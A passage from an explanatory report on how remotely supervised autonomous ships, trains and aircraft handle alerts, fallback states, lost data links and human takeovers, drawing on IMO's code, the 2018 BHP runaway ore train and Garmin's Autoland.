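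Crewed ships already far exceed this. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) analysed more than 40 million alarm-related events on 11 vessels and concluded that most alarms offer little operational value, disrupt rest and push crews towards risky workarounds. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* reports that one large cruise ship averaged 105 alarms an hour, while its engineers guessed 22. The difference suggests that the engineers had stopped noticing most of them. Many of these alarms may be accurate but require no action, in which case better sensors would not reduce them. A company that sends a ship's existing alarms ashore would give its staff there the same problem.

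### Priorities, and one alert per situation

Chapter 13 of IMO's code for autonomous ships covers alerts. It builds on IMO's *Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010), which apply to conventional ships, and uses the same four priority levels. The highest is the emergency alarm, reserved for immediate danger to human life or to the ship and its machinery. An ordinary alarm also calls for immediate attention and action, to keep the ship operating safely. Warnings and cautions rank below it.

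An alert's priority should depend on what still works as well as on what has failed. If one of three position receivers fails, a caution may be enough, because the other two still give a reliable position. If a second one fails, the ship can no longer identify which source is wrong, so the same kind of fault should get a higher priority.

IMO's recommendation of one alert per situation matters because a single fault can set off many detectors. If a power supply fails, a cooling pump may stop, the engine may overheat and the automation may then reduce speed. If each event raised its own alert, the operator would have to work out that all four had one cause. A standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2018) covers combining and grouping alerts to reduce this nuisance. Grouping could hide a second, unrelated fault, so the operator needs to be able to open the group and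 see what it contains.

The standard also covers escalation. The UK government's *Bridge alert management* requires a test to confirm that the sound of a remotely silenced alert returns after 30 seconds if nobody has acknowledged the alert.

### Cause and consequence together

IMO wants an alert to give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do. The sound should lead the operator to the screen for the relevant function, which should be able to show at least the cause and related information to help with the decision. For example, "Camera 2 degraded: small boats ahead may go undetected" is more useful than "Camera 2 degraded" alone, because the operator doesn't have to remember what camera 2 is for to see why the fault matters.

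Christensen and colleagues asked their models for this kind of explanation, with a limit of 15 words each for what was visible, what it implied and what to do. In one field run, the text mentioned a flag on a buoy to starboard, the possibility of divers in the water, and a slow course up the middle of the channel. The five people who took over the boat preferred short text and wanted the hazard marked on the camera picture, with its distance and direction. They also wanted to know when the system had last detected it. Three of the five had never driven a boat, so professional operators might want different things.

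A fluent explanation can also mislead. When the models failed to recognise a hazard, they sometimes still gave sensible general advice, such as slowing down or keeping clear. An operator who reads this may assume the system has interpreted the scene correctly, and may not look for a diver it missed. Showing the camera image beside the text gives the operator a chance to notice the missed hazard.

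### Warning before the limit

IMO's list of alerts includes one for a critical system that has left its ODD or is about to leave it. An alert sent before the system leaves is much more useful to someone who isn't at the controls. Suppose the wind limit is 15 metres per second, and the wind has reached 12 and is rising by 1 every ten minutes. It will reach the limit in half an hour. If the crew is asleep and needs 20 minutes to be ready, as Rødseth and colleagues assumed, the alert has to go out by the time the wind reaches 13.

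If the system alerts the crew early and the wind then eases, they will have got up for nothing. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, which is about warning drivers of approaching emergency vehicles, points out that an earlier alert is more likely to be false because the threat has more time to disappear. Giving alerts different priorities can reduce this problem. If the system first issues a warning with the time the wind is predicted to cross the limit, and raises an alarm only if the wind keeps rising, a wrong forecast does less damage to the operator's trust in alarms. This helps a sleeping crew less than an operator awake at a desk, because even the warning has to wake the crew.

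The other examples in chapter 13 are alerts for equipment failures, such as a loss of backup, and for entering a fallback state or failing to reach one. The remote operations centre (ROC) should also raise alerts about its own power, screens, software and communications, because a frozen screen may otherwise look the same as one showing a ship with nothing wrong.

### Screens that show several ships

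IMO wants alerts from several ships on one screen to be grouped by ship, and the operator should be able to pass the alerts for selected ships to another workstation. Other workstations may display a task's alerts, but only the workstation of the person in charge of that task should allow them to be acknowledged or silenced. Actions at one workstation should be visible at the others concerned. These rules make it less likely that two people each assume the other has dealt with an alert, or that someone silences an alert for a ship that isn't theirs.

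An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm. The ships' problems probably have a common cause, such as interference with satellite navigation, which could remove the backup on all of them at once. In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the ship's master, should be able to take control until it is over.

Operators need to know which ship to deal with first, and sorting alerts by ship doesn't show this by itself. *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries* (Yang, 2026) proposes one screen that ranks what needs attention across the fleet and a second for diagnosing the selected event. Two people from the ferry project found the overall logic understandable, but nobody has tested the design in operation.

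Chapter 13 doesn't set a maximum number of alerts per hour, an acceptable share of false alerts, or a minimum warning time before a system leaves its ODD. Such limits would be hard to set for every kind of ship, but without them a company could follow the chapter's structure and still overwhelm its operators.

The older bridge standard may also be a poor basis to build on. IMPA (2026), the international association of maritime pilots, reports that an IMO sub-committee working on engine-room alerts rejected the current approach to bridge alerts and concluded that a better one was needed. In Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards*, a speaker for the marine engineers' institute IMarEST argues that bridge teams and engineers have fundamentally different needs and should have separate standards. Separate standards will be difficult to keep in an ROC if the same operator is eventually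 responsible for both navigation and machinery.

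## What does the vehicle do before a human responds?

After an alert, the vehicle keeps moving until the operator acts. Rødseth and colleagues allow one minute for a crew that is awake but busy to respond, and a ship at 12 knots covers about 370 metres in that time. They allow 20 minutes for a sleeping crew, during which the ship covers 7.4 km. If the data link has failed, an operator ashore may never receive the alert. The vehicle therefore needs a safe action it can take without help.

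Designers also have to decide how soon that action should begin. Suppose a ship is ten minutes from shallow water and needs four minutes to stop, so the time budget is six minutes. Waiting the full six minutes gives the operator the best chance to respond before the ship acts, but leaves no time for anything else if the engines then fail to reverse. Slowing down at once leaves time to try the anchor, and gives the operator longer to respond because the ship takes more time to reach the shallows, but the ship will sometimes slow down unnecessarily.

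### From degraded to unsafe

Under chapters 4 and 8 of IMO's code for autonomous ships, a degraded ship is still within its operational envelope (OE). A ship that leaves the OE should enter a fallback state, and if the situation goes beyond what the fallback can handle, a contingency plan should take effect. A ship that has left its OE without reaching a fallback state is in an *unsafe state*, which could lead directly to an accident.

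This example, with invented limits, shows how an uncrewed coastal ship might go through all of these. The ship has two radars and several cameras. With only one radar working, its OE allows it to sail only while the cameras can see at least two nautical miles.

| What happens | Condition of the ship | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Both radars work and the weather is clear | Normal operation | Sails at 12 knots |
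| One radar fails | Degraded state, still within the OE | Sails on and alerts the operator |
| Fog cuts visibility to half a mile | Outside the OE, so it needs a fallback state | Leaves the traffic lane and holds position with its thrusters |
| A thruster fails and the ship starts to drift | First fallback lost, second one available | Drops anchor |
| The anchor drags towards the lane | Unsafe state | Contingency plan: the master ashore warns nearby ships and calls a tug |

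The radar failure mattered little until fog stopped the cameras from compensating for it. This is why IMO wants the OE to account for all reasonably foreseeable degraded states. The conditions can also occur in a different order. If the second radar had failed just as the fog closed in, the ship would have gone straight from degraded to unsafe, with no reliable way to find a path out of the traffic.

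Getting into a fallback state takes time too. If the ship takes ten minutes to leave the lane, it is outside its OE but not yet holding position during that time, and on a strict reading of IMO's definition it is unsafe throughout. A designer can avoid this by having the ship leave the lane before thickening fog reduces visibility to the limit.

The IMO wants companies to define each fallback in advance, including how the ship enters it and recovers from it. Depending on the risk, the ship should have more than one independent fallback available at all times during normal operation.

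In chapter 9, "fallback state" instead means that a system keeps operating at reduced performance after a failure. Under chapter 8, that would usually be a degraded state. A company and a regulator that read different chapters could disagree about whether a ship has a fallback state.

### No fallback is safe everywhere

A ship has several fallbacks, a train has fewer, and an aircraft must land on a runway whatever it does first.

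| Fallback | Where it works | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ship slows down | Open water | Strong wind or current, because the rudder works less well at low speed |
| Ship holds position | Plenty of room, with thrusters and positioning working | A narrow channel, where it blocks other ships |
| Ship anchors | Shallow water with a firm seabed | Deep water, or above cables and pipelines |
| Ship continues on its track | A clear route, with sensors working | Crossing traffic, if the fault affects collision avoidance |
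| Train brakes to a stop | Open, level track | A tunnel if the train is on fire, a level crossing, or a steep gradient |
| Train crawls to a chosen stopping place | A fault that worsens slowly, such as a hot bearing | An obstruction ahead, or failing brakes |
| Aircraft flies to an airport and lands | Enough fuel, working navigation and a free runway | A closed or occupied runway, or a false position |

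The table should not list stopping the engines as a way to stop a ship, because a ship without power drifts. In a two-knot current, it moves about 1.2 km in 20 minutes, which in a busy channel may be far enough to hit something before a sleeping crew is ready to act. Other vessels may not keep clear of an autonomous ship that stops in a lane, because IMO's code gives it no privilege over conventional ships.

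The right fallback therefore changes along the route, and the company has to plan it section by section. This is fairly easy on a railway, because the track is fixed and the company can mark the tunnels, crossings and gradients where a train should avoid stopping. Rio Tinto, for example, has defined stopping places for trains with hot bearings. But the train also needs to distinguish between types of problem. If a wagon is on fire in a tunnel, the train should keep rolling until it is out, but if there is another train ahead, it should brake even inside the tunnel.

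### A stop that lasted an hour

On 5 November 2018, a loaded BHP ore train ran for about 91 km through the Pilbara with nobody on board. The train was manually driven, and its driver had climbed down to secure it after it stopped. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022), explains why the train stopped safely and then moved again an hour later.

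The train had 268 wagons, was nearly 2.9 km long and weighed about 42,500 tonnes. At about 3:38 a.m., on a downhill stretch, a connector separated in the cable that carried power and brake commands to the wagons. This triggered automatic emergency braking, and the train stopped within about two minutes on a 1.5% gradient.

An electronic device on each wagon then held the brakes on. On most of the train these devices had lost their power supply and were running on batteries. To save the batteries, they switched off after 60 minutes, as an American industry standard specified, and returned control of the brakes to the older air system. That system applies the brakes when pressure drops in a pipe running along the train. The pipe was still at full pressure, so the brakes released.

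The driver could have prevented this by moving the brake handle to its emergency position before leaving the cab, which would have emptied the pipe. BHP's procedure included this step, but the company relied heavily on drivers to remember it and had not clearly explained why it mattered. The driver missed the step and went along the train in the dark setting handbrakes. The controller sent a maintenance gang to help, but they mistakenly started setting handbrakes on an empty train on the next track.

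The driver had passed more than 100 wagons when the brakes released at 4:38 and the train began to roll. It reached 162 km/h on a line where loaded trains are limited to 60. Controllers told the drivers of other trains to stop, get out and move to a safe place. Then they set a crossover to switch the runaway between tracks and derail it. The train reached the crossover at 144 km/h and derailed, destroying 245 wagons, two locomotives and about two kilometres of track. Nobody was injured.

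A stop is a fallback only if it lasts until someone has dealt with the cause. This stop had a limit of an hour, and nothing warned the driver or the controller that time was running out. IMO's definition of a fallback response for ships includes both entering the fallback state and staying safely in it. A ship holding position on batteries and an aircraft circling on its remaining fuel have similar time limits.

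After the accident, BHP required drivers to complete a form and confirm their actions with train control before leaving the cab. An uncrewed train has no driver to follow this procedure, so it would have to empty the brake pipe itself. It would need to do this well before the batteries or the timer ran out, because a response team may need more than an hour to reach it.

### How long should silence last?

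A data link often fails without any notice to the vehicle. Messages stop arriving, and at first a late message looks the same as a lost one. Designers can have the remote operations centre (ROC) send a short message at regular intervals and use a timer on the vehicle to detect missed ones. After several misses in a row, the vehicle treats the link as lost.

Lost messages, like the harbour monitor's false alarms, tend to come in clusters, so waiting two more seconds prevents fewer false drop-outs than it would if losses were random. If the ROC sent one message a second and one in a hundred went missing at random, three in a row would go missing about once every 12 days, and five in a row about once in 300 years. But if a bridge or a crane blocks the antenna for 20 seconds, a three-second timer and a five-second timer both run out.

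A 30-second timer would avoid that false alarm, but a ship at 12 knots covers 185 metres in that time, and an aircraft flying at 300 km/h covers 2.5 km. Whether this matters depends mostly on what the link is for. If someone ashore is steering, as on the Dutch barges, nobody is in control while the link is silent. A vehicle that steers itself, with the operator only supervising, can wait much longer, provided no other exception comes up in the meantime.

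The response can also come in stages. A ship might continue on its approved plan for the first minute, then slow down, and go to a holding position only after ten minutes. A short drop-out would then cause little disruption. The ship also needs a rule for when the link comes back, because a poor connection may return for five seconds and vanish again. The ship should not carry out old commands queued during the outage. IMO wants both the ship and the ROC to show clearly where the ship is being controlled from, and wants control to be maintained during a transfer.

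The link can fail in one direction while still working in the other. If the ship's reports reach the ROC but commands do not reach the ship, the operator's display looks normal, and the operator discovers the failure only when the ship does not respond to a command. A test message that the ship has to answer would reveal the failure earlier.

### Two links and their shared weaknesses

A second link helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. Two links that each work 99% of the time are each down for about 88 hours a year. If their failures are unrelated, both are down together for less than an hour a year. But if both use a power supply that fails 0.1% of the time, that supply alone leaves the vehicle without communication for almost nine hours a year, and adding a third link on the same supply would barely reduce that.

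Chapter 17 of IMO's code calls for connectivity that keeps its capacity after any single failure, with further redundancy depending on the risk assessment. The company should rank the data in advance so that the most important gets through when capacity falls. A stop command, for example, would go ahead of camera video. The ship and the ROC should monitor the connection against its requirements and respond to poor performance as well as complete loss, using a fallback if necessary. Another chapter requires the machinery to tolerate a lost or inadequate connection.

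The chapter sets no maximum detection time or minimum availability. A single figure is unlikely to suit both a ship in mid-ocean and a ship entering Rotterdam. But without a common figure, each company has to justify its own timer, and regulators in different countries may accept very different ones.

The company may have to cut the link on purpose if an intruder gains control of the ROC, because a working connection could then carry commands that the ship should not obey. IMO asks for a separate mechanism to shut down communications in that case. The ship should then go into a fallback state until a secure ROC or another control location, possibly on the ship itself, can take over. The mechanism also needs protection, because an attacker who triggered it could stop the ship without taking control of it.

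### Lost links in the air

A *lost-link procedure* is a plan, prepared in advance, for what an uncrewed aircraft does if it loses its link. It covers how long the aircraft waits for the connection to return, which route it follows and where it lands. Air traffic controllers need the plan too, because they cannot redirect the aircraft and may have to move others out of its way.

The difficult case is a link that fails just after the aircraft has left its planned route. Suppose a controller has turned a cargo aircraft 30 degrees to pass behind an airliner. If the aircraft returns to its route as soon as the link fails, it may turn towards the airliner, but keeping the new heading may take it towards high ground or away from its airport. A fixed delay before it rejoins the route would give controllers time to separate the two aircraft, as long as they know the delay. The ground line between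 remote pilots and controllers that Rose asked Congress for would also help, since the pilot could still tell controllers what the aircraft would do.

Waiting for the link to come back uses fuel, so the procedure needs a point at which the aircraft stops waiting and lands. By then the destination may have bad weather or a blocked runway. No pilot can choose another airport while the link is down, so the software would have to choose one as well as fly the approach.

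### An aircraft that picks its own airport

Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, already sells a system that does both for small aircraft with people on board. It built Autoland for flights on which the pilot can no longer fly. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* gives three ways to activate it:

- A pilot or passenger activates it by hand.
- The system senses erratic flying, steadies the aircraft and gets no response from the pilot.
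- A separate emergency mode, which responds to low cabin pressure, brings the aircraft down to a lower altitude, and the pilot then fails to respond to a check.

Autoland chooses only among airports with a published satellite-based approach. Its choice depends on weather, wind and runway length, and it favors airports with a control tower. EASA's *Emergency Autoland* also lists fuel range and terrain as factors. According to the magazine Twin & Turbine, the software weights each factor and ranks the airports in less than a second.

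The system sets the aircraft's transponder to 7700, the emergency code, and broadcasts a mayday on the pilot's last selected frequency and on the emergency frequency. It then pauses for 25 seconds so that controllers can move other traffic. A second message gives the aircraft's position, its chosen airport and runway, and the minutes until landing. After landing, the aircraft stays on the runway and keeps broadcasting that it is there.

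Controllers have to clear the airspace, because Autoland does not avoid other aircraft or follow controllers' instructions. It does not check for closed runways, and it may land against the direction of traffic. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, points out that it also cannot break off a landing and try again. Clearing the airspace for one aircraft is acceptable in a rare emergency, but would be much less acceptable if a fleet of cargo aircraft needed it every week.

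### The first real emergency

On 20 December 2025, a twin-engined King Air left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. It suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. Autoland engaged automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver. Garmin told FlightGlobal that this was the first use "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency", and that 1,700 aircraft had the system.

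The automatic broadcasts reported "pilot incapacitation", but AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) made clear that neither pilot was incapacitated. Both had put on oxygen masks. The company operating the aircraft said the pilots chose to leave Autoland on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They were ready to take over if Autoland malfunctioned.

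According to the FAA's description, conscious pilots should have been able to prevent the activation by responding to the check after the descent. The company said that the system engaged as designed, but did not say whether the pilots saw a check and left it unanswered. The FAA's description dates from the system's early versions, so the aircraft may also have had different software.

The false message shows a weakness in automatic reports to controllers. The system had detected low pressure but transmitted a conclusion about the pilots. Controllers who believed it would expect no answer from the cockpit, and the pilots could not easily correct it. The Air Current reports that another pilot in the area recorded one of the crew explaining that they could speak only on the emergency frequency. A message limited to what the system had measured and was about to do would have been accurate and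 just as useful to controllers.

The landing is good evidence that Autoland can work in bad weather over difficult terrain. But it is a single case, and two pilots who could have taken over were watching.

It also doesn't follow that cargo aircraft could rely on the same equipment. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that regulators accepted lower reliability because a flight with no working pilot is otherwise unlikely to end well. If an aircraft needs its emergency landing $\lambda$ times per flight hour, and the landing fails with probability $f$, the accidents from failed landings come to

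$$\lambda f \text{ per flight hour.}$$

An uncrewed aircraft needs a far more reliable automatic landing system than a crewed aircraft that uses one only when its pilot is incapacitated. Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million hours and one automatic landing in 100 fails. The crewed aircraft would have one such accident every 100 million hours, and almost all of these accidents would be on flights that would have crashed without the system. If an uncrewed aircraft needed the same system after a lasting link loss once every 10,000 hours, it would have one accident every million hours. It would also land automatically on ordinary flights, so it would use the system even more often. Reliable Robotics told The Air Current that it is designing its autopilot to meet the existing standards for automatic landing in normal use, as well as those for small aircraft.

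### One fault, several failures

Fallbacks often depend on the same equipment as the systems they are meant to replace. On the BHP train, automatic train protection detected that the train was rolling and sent a brake request, and it did so again when the train passed a red signal and exceeded the speed limit. Every request went to the electronic brake system, which had already stopped holding most of the wagons, and the train protection could not empty the brake pipe itself. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that BHP had managed changes to its brakes and train protection mainly one system at a time and had missed how the systems would interact after certain faults.

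Autoland also depends on satellite navigation. If it loses the GPS signal, the aircraft flies straight on and does not attempt to land until the signal returns. That is tolerable if the fallback started because the pilot was sick, but not if it started because someone was jamming GPS. On a ship, a false signal could be worse than a lost one, because the ship might raise no alert and then hold position in the wrong place.

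A power failure can disable the transmitter and the thrusters at the same time, and a fire can burn through the cables to both. IMO therefore wants the risk assessment to cover events that affect several systems at once, and the protection to consist mainly of independent layers. It also says that if a fire breaks out in a compartment containing equipment directly linked to controlling the ship, the ship should stay under control or enter a fallback state. If the fire is confined to any other compartment, the ship should stay under control without entering a fallback state.

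Designers can check for shared weaknesses by listing everything the alert and each fallback need, including power, position, sensors, software and cables, and looking for items that appear more than once. A few will remain because they cannot be duplicated, such as a ship's hull or a train's wheels. For those cases, the ROC can raise its own alert when a vehicle's regular messages stop. The operator then knows that something is wrong, but may have to send a tug or a repair crew to find out what.

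## How quickly and how well can a person take over?

A ship that holds position after a fault still needs someone to find out what went wrong and decide what to do next. How long that takes depends mostly on where the person was when the alert came and how much they already knew. Captains called to the bridge of an ordinary ship in an emergency say they need about three minutes. Drivers of partly automated cars take about three seconds, but they are already in their seats with the road in front of them. An operator in a remote operations centre (ROC) may also be seated at the controls but, like the captain, know little about the situation when the alert comes.

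### The parts of a takeover

The total takeover time is the sum of the times the operator needs to notice the alert, reach the controls, understand the situation, decide what to do and act:

$$T = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{reach}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}}.$$

Separating the parts of takeover time is useful because a remedy often shortens only one of them. Putting the controls on the operator's desk removes most of the time spent reaching them, but it doesn't help the operator understand the situation any sooner. Adding the parts together is slightly simplified because they can overlap, as when an operator slows the ship while still working out what is happening.

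IMO defines situational awareness as perceiving the surroundings and the condition of the ship's systems, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. An operator can do the first two and fail at the last, for example by recognising a ferry on the screen but not expecting it to turn across the ship's bow towards its berth.

The time until a person first touches a control is a poor measure of a takeover, though it is easy to record. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on automated cars, cites experiments in which the time drivers took to get ready at the controls hardly changed with the situation. This movement may be largely a reflex, so timing it does not distinguish an easy takeover from a hard one. The review instead measures the time until the first conscious input, which researchers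 usually take to be a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way.

On a ship, touching the controls early can make things worse. Porathe describes a joystick with a button that suspends automatic operation. An operator who presses it immediately takes over within a second, but also switches off the system that was avoiding the other ship, perhaps before knowing where that ship is. Even a deliberate turn may be in the wrong direction. A better test would record how close the ships passed and whether the operator had to reverse the first manoeuvre. Researchers could also pause the simulator and ask the operator what each nearby ship was about to do.

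### Why rare interventions are hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to leave people the hardest work. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including situations they could not foresee. The operator also loses the routine work that keeps their skills up. Better automation therefore makes interventions rarer and leaves people less prepared for them. Porathe expects this in remote operations centres (ROCs), where operators may lose their "ship sense" as well as their skill at manoeuvring.

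People are also bad at watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and report an occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half hour. French maritime doctors have warned that monotonous work on increasingly automated ships may reduce seafarers' attention and vigilance (Linington, *Maritime malaise*, 2019).

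Supervision by exception avoids much of the vigilance problem, because the operator waits for an alert instead of watching. But an operator who hasn't been controlling or watching a process is what researchers call *out of the loop*, and has to catch up before taking over. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with an automated adviser for a navigation task. When the adviser failed, people who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide than people who had worked without it, though the effects were smaller with partial automation.

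Over-reliance can add to the delay, because an operator who has seen a problem clear by itself many times may expect it to clear again. On the morning of 23 March 2019, the generators of the cruise ship Viking Sky raised 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, and each one cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm off the Norwegian coast, the automation shut the generators down to protect them, and the ship lost propulsion. Porathe, who reconstructed the events from an interim investigation report and other accounts, presumes that the engine crew did not realise the warnings could lead to a sudden shutdown. The crew were qualified engineers on board, so distance from the ship was not the reason.

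### Three minutes to the bridge

*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. To the captain, the ship has been running by itself until the call, much like an automated ship with a crew resting on board. The captains estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand enough to make decisions, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call.

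The survey also asked about two particular calls.

| Call | Average time to take over | Average time budget |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

Captains took about as long to reach the bridge after stressful calls as after other calls, although the stressful calls left them less time. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that captains hurry to the bridge whatever the problem is and find out how urgent it is when they get there. Collision avoidance was the most common cause of stressful calls, which may mean that officers called too late.

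These figures suggest that the one minute Rødseth and colleagues allowed for a crew that is awake but busy may be too short. If captains need three minutes on average, a system designed around one minute would often alert them too late. However, the captains gave their times from memory, and only 37 of them answered every question. More experienced captains did not report faster takeovers, but the survey did not cover the quality of their decisions.

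An ROC operator has less distance to cover than a captain in a cabin. But an officer who has been watching the situation develop usually briefs the captain, while a person taking over directly from the automation gets no such briefing. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 captains found the officer's handover effective. Only 18 found the bridge's automatic messages and alarms effective, and 11 found them ineffective. Lynch adds in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that remote operators lack the physical cues they would have on board and so depend more on their equipment. An operator ashore could therefore be faster or slower than the captains, and the survey doesn't show which.

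### What simulator experiments found

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 navigators and gamers in a simulated shore control centre. Each participant first dealt with a critical event that the automation had detected, then with one they had to detect themselves.

| What the researchers varied | Conditions | Result |
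|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamers or navigators | Neither group did better than the other |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, but had only minor effects on performance |
| Vessels supervised | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 seconds |
| Decision support | Available or not | Worse without it |

The result on monitoring time weakens but doesn't refute the simplest version of the vigilance argument, that a bored operator must perform badly. Half an hour is roughly when Mackworth's participants began to miss more signals, and a ship's watch commonly lasts four hours. People in an experiment also expect something to happen, whereas an operator on a quiet night may not.

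The gamers may have done as well as the navigators because the task depended mostly on reading a screen and steering, which gamers practise a lot. The experiment is not evidence that they would know how a loaded ship behaves in a storm or what to tell the coastguard. The IMO asks that remote operators meet at least the qualification standards in the international convention on seafarers' training.

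Even the longer time limit in this experiment was only a minute, which would be very short notice on the open sea and may still be too short for many people. Christensen and colleagues cite early experiments on highly automated inland vessels that suggest takeovers take more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations.

Aviation experiments give a wider range, because the person may be asleep. The European airliner study found that grogginess can last 35 minutes, more than three times the captains' average time budget for either kind of call. Even a pilot who is awake and at the controls can make a poor decision, as the lone pilot did in choosing the wrong airport. Reliable's remote pilot talks to controllers throughout the flight and so should understand it better than someone waiting for an alert.

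On freight railways, accidents are more informative than experiments. In the hour before BHP's train ran away, the people sent to help went to the wrong train. More time would have helped only if they had first found the right one.

### Why car results don't transfer

Car researchers have measured far more takeovers. In one analysis of 520 takeover cases, summarised by Liang and colleagues, the average time was 2.72 seconds, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The average across 1,143 cases reported by car manufacturers is only 1.14 seconds. Results can therefore differ considerably even between a car simulator and a real car.

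A takeover time of two or three seconds would be badly misleading for a ship's operator. A car driver looks after one vehicle, can see the road by looking up, and uses controls that respond almost immediately, whereas the operator may have to find out which ship raised the alert, where it is and what the weather is like there.

Two findings about drivers seem likely to apply more widely. The first is that drivers take over more slowly in complicated surroundings. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task needed 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. The second is that a minority of drivers take much longer than average.

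That minority matters a great deal when a company sets a time budget. Suppose that 90 of 100 takeovers last two minutes and the other ten last 11 minutes. The average is 2.9 minutes, the same as the captains' estimate for emergencies. If the budget is eight minutes, the average is well within it, but one takeover in ten comes too late. A designer therefore needs to know how often $T$ exceeds the budget, which the average alone doesn't show.

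### Time needed and time available

Here are some examples with invented round numbers. Two ships are approaching each other at a combined 30 knots. The automated ship detects the other at six nautical miles and has to begin its turn by the time they are two miles apart. The time budget is

$$\frac{6-2}{30}\ \text{hours} = 8\ \text{minutes}.$$

An operator who takes three minutes has five to spare, which is enough to check the radar again or call the other ship. Each mile of detection range adds two minutes. If rain delays detection until the ships are four miles apart, the total time available falls to four minutes, and at three miles it is only two. Improving the sensors may therefore help more than further training for the operator.

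The automated ship can also slow down to give a person more time to take over. If both ships were making 15 knots and the automated one halves its speed, they close at 22.5 knots, and the eight minutes become about 10 minutes 40 seconds. This ignores the time it takes to slow down and assumes that the ship still turns well enough at the lower speed.

A freight train gives a person much less room to react. At 80 km/h, it covers 500 metres in about 22 seconds. If its brakes slow it by 0.3 metres per second every second, it needs about 820 metres to stop, so it would hit an obstacle 500 metres ahead even if a person saw the obstacle and braked instantly.

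| Delay before braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None | 50 km/h |
| 10 seconds | 65 km/h |
| 20 seconds | 77 km/h |

No takeover can prevent this collision, but automatic braking can make it less severe. An operator who takes 20 seconds to apply the brakes would need to see the obstacle from nearly 1.3 km away to avoid a collision. Locomotive cameras can seldom be relied on to show an obstacle at that distance on a curve or in fog, so a detector at the crossing is a much better safeguard.

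An aircraft 150 metres above the runway and descending at four metres per second will touch down in about 38 seconds. A remote pilot who was already following the approach might be able to abort it in that time. A pilot busy with another task probably could not, especially over a satellite link that delays both the picture and the command.

### Which exceptions someone ashore can resolve

Even with enough time, a remote operator can act only if the ROC receives the necessary information and the vehicle has a control that works remotely. Operators therefore cannot intervene in some slow emergencies, as well as most fast ones.

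| Exception | Time available | What a remote operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Storm forecast on the planned route | Hours | Choose another route |
| Ship approaching from six miles away | Several minutes | Change course or speed, if the sensors show the surrounding traffic |
| Train stopped with a hot bearing | As long as the brakes hold | Assess the fault and send a team, but not repair it |
| Engine-room fire | Minutes | Close vents and release gas, if the ship has remote controls for both |
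| Truck on the track 500 m ahead | 22 seconds | Nothing that prevents the collision |
| Fault just before an aircraft lands | Seconds | Very little, unless already following the approach |

The Viking Sky accident shows why time alone isn't enough. An oil-pressure alarm came at 13:37, and the ship lost all power at 13:58. Most of the surveyed captains could have reached the bridge several times over in those 21 minutes. But someone ashore would also have needed to recognise that the alarms meant the ship could lose propulsion, and to have a way to delay the shutdown.

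Porathe argues that the crew should have been able to delay the shutdown, because sheltered water was only half an hour away. But the generators were short of oil and might have broken down completely if they had kept running, leaving the engineers on board unable to restart them. The engineers did restart them after about half an hour, when the ship was about ten minutes from grounding. On an uncrewed ship, recovery would have depended on whether the generators could be restarted remotely.

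### Passing control from one station to another

Control may also have to pass between people, for example from an ROC in one country to an ROC in another, or from the shore to someone who has just boarded. Paragraph 18.2.5 of IMO's code covers these transfers. It includes the rules already described on having a single, clearly indicated control location and keeping control throughout. The control stations, the ROCs and the ship should also be able to transfer and synchronise all the necessary information. Transfers should work even during an emergency or a failure at the ROC or control station, and during recovery from a failure.

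Designers have to put the handover steps in the right order to meet these conditions. In one possible sequence, the new station loads the ship's route and active alerts, and its operator confirms that they match the ship's own records. The ship then transfers control to the new station and stops accepting commands from the old one. If the new operator never confirms the match, the old station keeps control.

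This sequence fails if the old station has lost power, because nobody there can agree to the transfer. The ship then needs a rule for accepting a new station without that agreement, and the rule must not let an intruder take control. A fallback can keep the ship safe while the new station proves its identity.

Moving the data takes much less time than bringing the new operator up to date. Chapter 14 therefore calls for enough time, resources and procedures for people to become aware of the situation and familiar with the ship and the ROC before they take command as master or take over a watch as remote operator. The data may not include everything the new operator needs. If the previous operator agreed by radio to pass behind a tanker, the new one could see the tanker on the screen but break the agreement because they didn't know about it. A short conversation between the two would help,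 as officers' briefings helped the surveyed captains.

In an emergency, these requirements can conflict. A failing ROC may have to transfer control within seconds, while the person taking over needs minutes to understand the situation. IMO sets no minimum time for either, and its separate requirement that operators have "ample time" to take over doesn't specify one.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

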